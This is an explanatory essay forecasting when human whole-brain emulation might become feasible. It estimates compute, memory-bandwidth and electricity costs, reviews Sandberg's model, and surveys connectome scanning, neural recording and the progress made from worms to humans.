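*Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* also looks at trends in brain mapping and recording. Its author, Igarashi, expects a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset's around 2044 and a human's probably later. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will now be the bigger challenge. The results so far suggest complexity, since computers can already hold as many simple neurons as the brain has.

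### When would $1 billion be enough?

According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10^10 16-bit FLOP/s, so $1 billion bought about 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is 90 times the estimated 10^18 needed for a spiking-level emulation, or nine times as much as needed if the true requirement is 10^19.

The electrical level needs 110 times as much as $1 billion bought, so the waiting-time formula gives

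t = D × log₂(10^22 / (9 × 10^19)) = 6.8 × D

For chemistry, the shortfall is a factor of 110,000, so the wait is 16.8 × D. The table gives the resulting dates for three constant doubling times. The last column instead uses the middle path for chips, in which the doubling time rises from three years to ten in 2045.

| Level of detail | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years | Middle path |
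|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | already affordable | already affordable | already affordable | already affordable |
| Electrical behaviour | 2037 | 2060 | 2094 | 2050 |
| Chemistry | 2054 | 2110 | after 2190 | about 2150 |

The electrical level becomes affordable before 2100 at all of these rates, but the chemical level does so only at the fastest. These dates are for an emulation that runs at normal speed on chips working at their 16-bit peak. They include only the price of the chips, because Epoch AI's prices leave out the rest of the server, the network, the building and the electricity. Changing these assumptions can shift the date for the electrical level by decades.

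| Change in assumptions for the electrical level | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2037 | 2060 | 2094 |
| The whole system costs twice as much as its chips | 2039 | 2065 | 2104 |
| The model needs ten times the peak speed, as the mouse simulation suggests | 2043 | 2077 | 2127 |
| The model needs 32-bit numbers on ordinary arithmetic units, which are 15 times slower on an H100 | 2044 | 2080 | 2133 |
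| The emulation runs at a hundredth of normal speed | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| The budget is $100 billion | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Five compartments per neuron are enough | already affordable | already affordable | already affordable |

The simplest way to save money is to run the emulation slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, it would live through less than four days in a year. It could still show whether it had the person's memories and skills, so it would count as a working emulation. But it would need as much computer memory as one running at full speed. A GB300 chip has 288 gigabytes and costs around $42,000, judging by Epoch AI's data, so $1 billion buys about 24,000 chips with a total of 7 petabytes. The roadmap's electrical model needs 10 petabytes, and the memory shortage in 2026 has made the missing capacity more expensive.

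Electricity would be a serious obstacle today. An H100 does 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so 10^22 FLOP/s would take about 7 gigawatts, the output of seven large nuclear reactors. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $6 billion a year. Chips at the estimated efficiency limit of ordinary silicon would need only 34 megawatts, or $30 million a year. Electricity could therefore be a minor expense by the late 2030s if chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate.

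Simulating the brain's chemistry would take 1,000 times as much power. Even if silicon chips reached their estimated efficiency limit, that would be 34 gigawatts, and the electricity alone would cost about $30 billion a year. Meeting the 2054 date in the table would therefore require a new kind of computing as well as chips that keep getting cheaper.

### When memory bandwidth is the limit

The calculations above assume that memory can supply data as fast as the chips can process it. Memory bandwidth per dollar has doubled only about every nine years, so a simulation limited by bandwidth would become affordable much later.

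Suppose that a program reads the entire state of the brain from memory at every update. The required bandwidth is then the memory in use multiplied by the number of updates per second. For the spiking level, that is

8 × 10^15 bytes × 1,000 per second = 8 × 10^18 bytes per second

The same calculation gives 10^20 for the electrical level and 10^22 for chemistry. LineShine's fast memory can move about 1.8 × 10^17 bytes per second in total. If the machine cost the typical $600 million, $1 billion would buy about 3 × 10^17 bytes per second.

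| Level of detail | Bandwidth needed | Shortfall on $1 billion | Doublings | Date at nine years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 8 × 10^18 bytes/s | 27 times | 4.7 | about 2069 |
| Electrical behaviour | 10^20 bytes/s | 330 times | 8.4 | about 2102 |
| Chemistry | 10^22 bytes/s | 33,000 times | 15 | about 2161 |

Whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic limits an emulation's speed depends on how many operations the program does for each byte it reads. Hardware bought for $1 billion can do about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. The spiking model needs about one operation per byte and the electrical model about 100, so bandwidth would limit both. The chemical model needs about 1,000, so arithmetic limits it for now. But arithmetic is getting cheaper so much faster than bandwidth that bandwidth would limit the chemical model too in about five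 years.

Programs don't have to read everything at every update, though. If each synapse receives at most one signal per second, an event-driven spiking model with 10^15 synapses fetches no more than about 8 × 10^15 bytes per second, and $1 billion would easily buy that bandwidth. Fiala estimated that the spiking level, with 10^14 synapses and a hundred updates a second, would need 2.6 × 10^17 bytes per second, which $1 billion would also just cover. Bandwidth is therefore unlikely to delay the spiking level until 2069, although scattered reads waste much of the bandwidth.

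The electrical level is harder, because the program must keep updating every compartment. The traffic would be only about 4 × 10^16 bytes per second with five compartments per neuron and ten one-byte variables in each, but 2,000 times as much with 10,000 compartments per neuron. In that case, the emulation might not be affordable until about 2102.

Designers could avoid this limit by keeping the whole model in memory on the processors. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) applies this approach to spiking networks. One of the earlier systems it cites ran a model of a small piece of cortex 20 times faster than real time.

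On-chip memory would take a lot of silicon, but perhaps not an impossible amount. The electrical model needs 10 petabytes, or 8 × 10^16 bits, and a 2 nm chip fits about 38 million bits of SRAM into each square millimetre. The memory would therefore fill 2.1 billion square millimetres, or about 30,000 wafers, which would cost $900 million at the reported price of $30,000 each. A working machine would cost several times more, since it would also need arithmetic units, packaging, links between chips and a new chip design. Still, a project with several billion dollars might get around a limit that would otherwise last until the next century. Waiting would not lower the cost much, because SRAM has hardly shrunk since the 5 nm generation.

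### Sandberg's model, with newer numbers

Sandberg's 2014 model combines uncertainty about computing, budgets, scanning and neuroscience. In just over half of the scenarios where emulation succeeds, sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met.

Each scenario has a randomly chosen level of detail, centred on detailed electrical models, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Its future computing prices follow an S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of historical data. Research on large-scale scanning starts within 30 years and takes about a decade. The time needed for neuroscience varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Only 2.4% of the successful scenarios produce an emulation before 2040.

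The results depend heavily on how the model extends past computing prices.

| Computing data and curve | Scenarios in which computing is never sufficient | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-shaped curve | 20% | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 |
| Nordhaus, S-shaped curve | 51% | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Steady exponential growth | none | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 |

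The Nordhaus version is less optimistic than its earlier median date of 2059 makes it look, because that median covers only the 49% of scenarios that succeed. Across all scenarios, the chance of an emulation is only about 25% by 2059 and about 37% by 2074. With Koh and Magee's data, the chance is 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080. Steady growth always reaches the target eventually, but most of its dates fall in the next century because it follows the slow long-run trend and leaves out the faster progress after 2000.

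Physical limits make the first version hard to believe. In its median scenario, a dollar buys 7.7 × 10^26 instructions per second in 2100, about nine million billion times what it bought in 2025. If each instruction erased just one bit at room temperature, a dollar's worth of hardware would use over 2 megawatts even at Landauer's limit. Sandberg noted that many of his efficiency scenarios reach or pass this limit after 2050, but his model doesn't include the cost of energy.

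With Nordhaus's data, the median for 2100 is equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^16 32-bit additions per second per dollar, roughly 140,000 times the 16-bit speed a dollar bought in 2025. That is between the middle and high paths for chips, so it is optimistic but not absurd. The Nordhaus version is therefore the better guide of the two, and its 51% failure rate deserves more attention than the 2064 median people usually quote.

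Budgets, by contrast, have grown. Sandberg's upper limit of $1 billion seemed generous in 2014, but in the last quarter of 2025 alone, companies spent about $60 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. A budget of $100 billion would shorten the wait by 6.6 doublings in price-performance, or about 20 years if each doubling takes three years. AI companies spend such sums because they expect customers to pay for the results, but brain emulation has no comparable market. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

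## What besides computing does a whole-brain emulation need?

Besides a fast enough computer, an emulation needs a scan of the brain's structure, recordings of its activity, and the rules by which the structure produces behaviour. Researchers have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly but less than a millionth of a human one, and they have never recorded every neuron at once in any animal. Lack of data now limits emulation more than lack of computing power. The most detailed recent forecast puts emulation of a human brain, though not a particular person's, between the late 2040s and the late 2090s.

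### Scanning the structure

A scan detailed enough to trace neurons destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

Each point in the images can cover only 10 to 20 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are tens of nanometres across. At 10 nanometres per point, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 points. At two bytes per point, the images fill one exabyte (10^18 bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would fill 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes.

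Tracing is harder than taking the pictures. A fibre 1 cm long crosses about 330,000 slices of 30 nm. If the software makes a mistake in only 0.001% of them, it makes 3.3 mistakes on average and has a 4% chance (e^−3.3) of making none. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) by Schons, a physician who led the project behind the State of Brain Emulation Report.

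Three recent methods could make mapping much cheaper:

- **Better tracing software.** Google's PATHFINDER, from 2025, rejects traced shapes that don't look like real neurons. It raises the amount of tissue a person can proofread in an hour about 84-fold, to 67,200 cubic micrometres.
- **Expansion microscopy.** A gel swells the tissue to as much as 20 times its original width, so that cheaper light microscopes can show the synapses. Dyes can also mark particular proteins.
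- **Barcodes.** E11 Bio, a nonprofit, makes each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, combinations, so neighbouring neurons rarely match. In a test on 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, automatic tracing became eight times as accurate.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but an emulation also needs data on what each connection does. Electron microscope images reveal the shape and size of a synapse, but little about the chemical it releases, the receptors on the other side, or the channels that control how easily a neuron fires. Those details determine whether a signal excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly.

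A synapse's size gives some indication of its strength. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex in which larger synapses had stronger effects. But nobody knows how well that relationship holds in other brain regions, individuals or species.

Neurons also influence each other without synapses. In a 2023 experiment on worms, Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons with light and measured the responses of others across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because a neuron can release chemicals called neuropeptides that reach cells it isn't connected to.

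A connectome is also a snapshot of a dead brain. Learning strengthens and weakens synapses, creates new ones and removes old ones, and a single scan can't show the rules for those changes.

### Recording the brain at work

Recordings of living brains supply some of the missing information and a way to test the finished model. Implanted electrodes can time each spike to the millisecond, but they reach at most a few thousand neurons. Researchers can record many more by genetically modifying neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. The largest such recording imaged about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but only twice a second, which is too slow to show individual spikes.

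The gap is enormous if a full recording means sampling every neuron 200 times a second, as Schons assumes. For a mouse's 70 million neurons, that is 1.4 × 10^10 samples a second, 7,000 times as many as in the largest optical recording. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the report, puts past growth in data collection at roughly fivefold a decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take

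10 × ln 7,000 / ln 5 = 55 years

or until about 2080. For a human brain it would take about a century.

Even that may be too optimistic, because light scatters in tissue and current microscopes can't show single cells more than about 1.5 mm deep. Optical recording also requires genetic changes, which ethical and technical limits restrict in people. So human emulation can't depend on recording every neuron.

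### Learning the rules from partial data

The main alternative is to predict a neuron's activity from its structure and chemistry. Schons compares this to speech recognition, in which software learns from recordings paired with their transcripts. Researchers would record activity in a small piece of a living animal's brain, then scan the same piece in detail. With enough of these paired examples, a program might learn to infer activity in tissue that nobody has recorded.

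Whisper, the speech program Schons uses as an example, needed 680,000 hours of audio. Nobody knows how much brain tissue would be enough. The first large paired dataset for a mammal, from the MICrONS project, cost $100 million for one cubic millimetre. Schons thinks new methods could reduce that to between $500,000 and $5 million, and that a proper test of the idea would cost $50 million to $100 million. He calls the approach speculative and unproven.

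Even where more recordings are possible, they may not be enough to determine the rules. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity, so a model can match the recordings and still have the wrong combination. Experiments that switch neurons on or off help rule out wrong combinations.

### Progress from worm to human

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped | Recorded at once | Closest match to the living animal |
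|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system | About 50% | Crawls in zigzags towards a simulated chemical |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | About 1% as single cells | 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming correct |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | 70% to 80%, about once a second | Responses of one eye-movement circuit |
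| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 0.2% | 1% to 2% | Firing rates in part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 0.00008% | Hundreds of neurons | Average activity of brain regions |

**The worm** is the strongest example for sceptics. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, yet no convincing emulation exists. One reason is that the map combined parts of several animals, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms. Most of the worm's neurons also seem to use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few, so OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to borrow values from other species. Neuropeptides are also very important in worms, but no simulation includes them.

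The worm is also hard to film. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Coloured labels now make it possible to tell almost all of a worm's neurons apart. In 2023, researchers published about 1,000 minutes of recordings from some 60 freely moving worms, covering about 150 neurons in each.

BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, uses some of the newer data. It simulates 136 neurons in detail. They control a body with 96 muscles, and the body's movements change what the neurons sense. But its makers checked only five of the neurons against direct electrical measurements, and the model reproduces only one kind of movement. Another group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting two minutes ahead would take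 recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

**The fruit fly** gives the best evidence that a connectome has predictive value. In 2024, Shiu and colleagues modelled over 127,000 neurons as simple integrate-and-fire units. They set the strength of each connection to

strength = W × number of synapses × sign

where the sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the same for the whole brain and was the only value they had to fit. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate.

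The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but most of the predictions concerned two well-studied circuits. The simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and the model can't learn. It also lacks a body, so it predicts which neurons respond but not how a fly moves.

**The zebrafish larva** has a transparent brain, which makes recording much easier. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, then scanned the same brain. Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. This would be the first vertebrate brain with both a wiring diagram and near-complete recordings. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, counted the zebrafish among animals with complete connectomes in December 2025, but the main datasets were still being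 proofread. A model of about 3,000 neurons from one fish has correctly predicted how groups of neurons in 20 others respond to eye position.

For **the mouse**, complete recording is no longer realistic. MICrONS mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, after recording the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons. By January 2025, people had proofread just over 1,700 of the output fibres. A separate model of the visual cortex, with 230,000 neurons, matched the firing rates of real neurons. Researchers later tested its pattern of electrical currents, found it was wrong, and had to adjust the connections.

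Researchers have mapped very little of the human brain in detail. The largest such map covers a cubic millimetre with about 16,000 cells, and people have fully proofread 104 of them. Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain use invented connections, so they test computers more than they test knowledge of the brain.

### Why data is the bottleneck

The State of Brain Emulation Report concludes in its summary that the main barrier to better models "is not hardware or algorithms" but a lack of good experimental data. The worm is evidence for this. According to Schons, a computer chip from the 1980s could simulate about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has, so computers have been fast enough for a simple worm model for about 40 years.

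This is compatible with Sandberg's model, in which computing is often the last requirement to be met for a detailed human emulation, because the report describes what limits today's models.

Emulating a small brain is the cheapest way to find out how much detail matters. Schons estimates that a faithful emulation of a fly or zebrafish larva would take three to eight years and about $100 million, most of it for recording and scanning 50 animals. He leaves out the cost of extra experiments on how connections change or how hormones and similar chemicals affect neurons, because he considers it too uncertain to guess, so his total is more likely to be too low than too high.

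### From a mouse map to a human one

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that producing a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks that the new methods could produce one in about five years for $100 million. Elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more plausible because the first project has to buy the microscopes. Researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute report longer estimates of another 10 to 15 years.

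A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and 2,400 times the volume. Scanning time depends on volume. Wellcome's plan for scanning a mouse brain used 20 electron microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years, so a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years. The table scales up the other figures in the same way, assuming proofreaders use PATHFINDER and cost $50 an hour.

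| | Mouse (500 mm³) | Human (1.2 million mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes for a five-year scan | 20 | 48,000 |
| Cost of imaging at Wellcome's prices | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Hours of proofreading | 7.4 million | 18 billion |
| Cost of proofreading | $370 million | $890 billion |

Software that makes a mouse connectome affordable is therefore still far from good enough for a human one. Proofreading would have to become almost fully automatic, and imaging much cheaper. Light microscopes may help with imaging, but they are not yet faster at the necessary resolution. One expansion method took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 cubic millimetres. At that rate, one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. A faster system has imaged a whole mouse brain in a day per colour, but too coarsely to trace every neuron.

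Schons's own extrapolation is lower, at about $100 billion for the first human map and tens of billions for each later one. He multiplies his $100 million estimate for a mouse by 1,000. Multiplying it by the ratio of brain volumes, about 2,400, gives $240 billion. Both totals are hundreds of times the annual worldwide funding for basic neuroscience research, which the report's summary puts at roughly $0.5 billion.

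But costs have been falling. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100. That is a 165-fold drop in 39 years, or a halving every 5.3 years. A human map would cost $8.6 billion at 10 cents per neuron and $860 million at one cent. The projected date for reaching those prices depends heavily on the starting point.

| Starting cost per neuron | Reaches 10 cents | Reaches 1 cent |
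|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in 2025 (complex mouse neurons) | 2095 | 2113 |
| $100 in 2025 (zebrafish larvae) | 2078 | 2095 |
| $1 in 2030 (projected with the new methods) | 2048 | 2065 |

The first row is the best guide to current methods, because human neurons, like mouse neurons, are large and complex. The last row assumes that the new methods succeed within a few years. If they do, a human connectome could become affordable around mid-century; otherwise, it may take until about 2100.

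### Would AGI bring emulation forward?

An AGI could take over much of the work. Software already does most of the tracing, and an AGI could also design experiments, fit models to data and direct laboratory robots. Thousands of copies could join a field that is now tiny. If AGI also made the economy much richer, a $100 billion scan would be easier to pay for.

Schons doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole process, which has dozens of steps that depend on one another. Chemical and physical processes limit how fast tissue work can go, and much of the skill comes from years of practice. If AI instantly did everything in Wellcome's 17-year plan except the imaging, the imaging would still take five years, so the project would be only 3.4 times as fast.

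Running more microscopes in parallel could shorten the imaging. Other steps are harder to speed up, because gels need time to set, animals need time to grow, and experiments on how memories change over months have to run that long. A careful project would also test its methods on whole mouse brains before scanning a human one, because a scan that misses an important molecule can't be repeated on the same brain. AGI could plausibly save decades compared with a small, poorly funded field, but it would still need years of laboratory work.

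AGI could also remove one of the main reasons to build emulations, which is to get cheaper labor. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, an AI could do a person's intellectual work on roughly $300,000 worth of chips, while even the simplest spiking emulation would need about $11 million worth.

Other reasons to emulate a brain would remain, such as studying brain diseases, testing treatments and preserving a person's mind. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped it could make advanced AI safer, but he is now less sure, given how fast AI is improving. Whether AGI speeds up emulation may therefore depend more on whether anyone still wants to fund the work than on what AGI can do.

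### Forecasts for a human emulation

Schons gives the most specific recent dates. If a fly or fish emulation succeeds first, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten more years and cost ten times as much, and the human one could take 20 to 50 more years, possibly until the late 2090s.

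He based the dates on conversations with experts and on technological trends, and gave no probabilities. The human date also assumes that costs will fall faster than they have in the past. In his 2025 guide, he allowed roughly 20 years for the 1,000-fold step from mouse to human, assuming that costs would fall about as fast as under Moore's law. At the rate since 1986, that step would take 53 years.

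In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle, also described human emulation as likely a few decades away, and gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish. One of the institute's researchers, Anton Arkhipov, co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation Report, so this is not an independent forecast.

These dates are for an easier target than emulating a specific person. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would have human abilities but not one person's memories and personality. He considers transferring a whole identity a further, more speculative step and gives no date for it.
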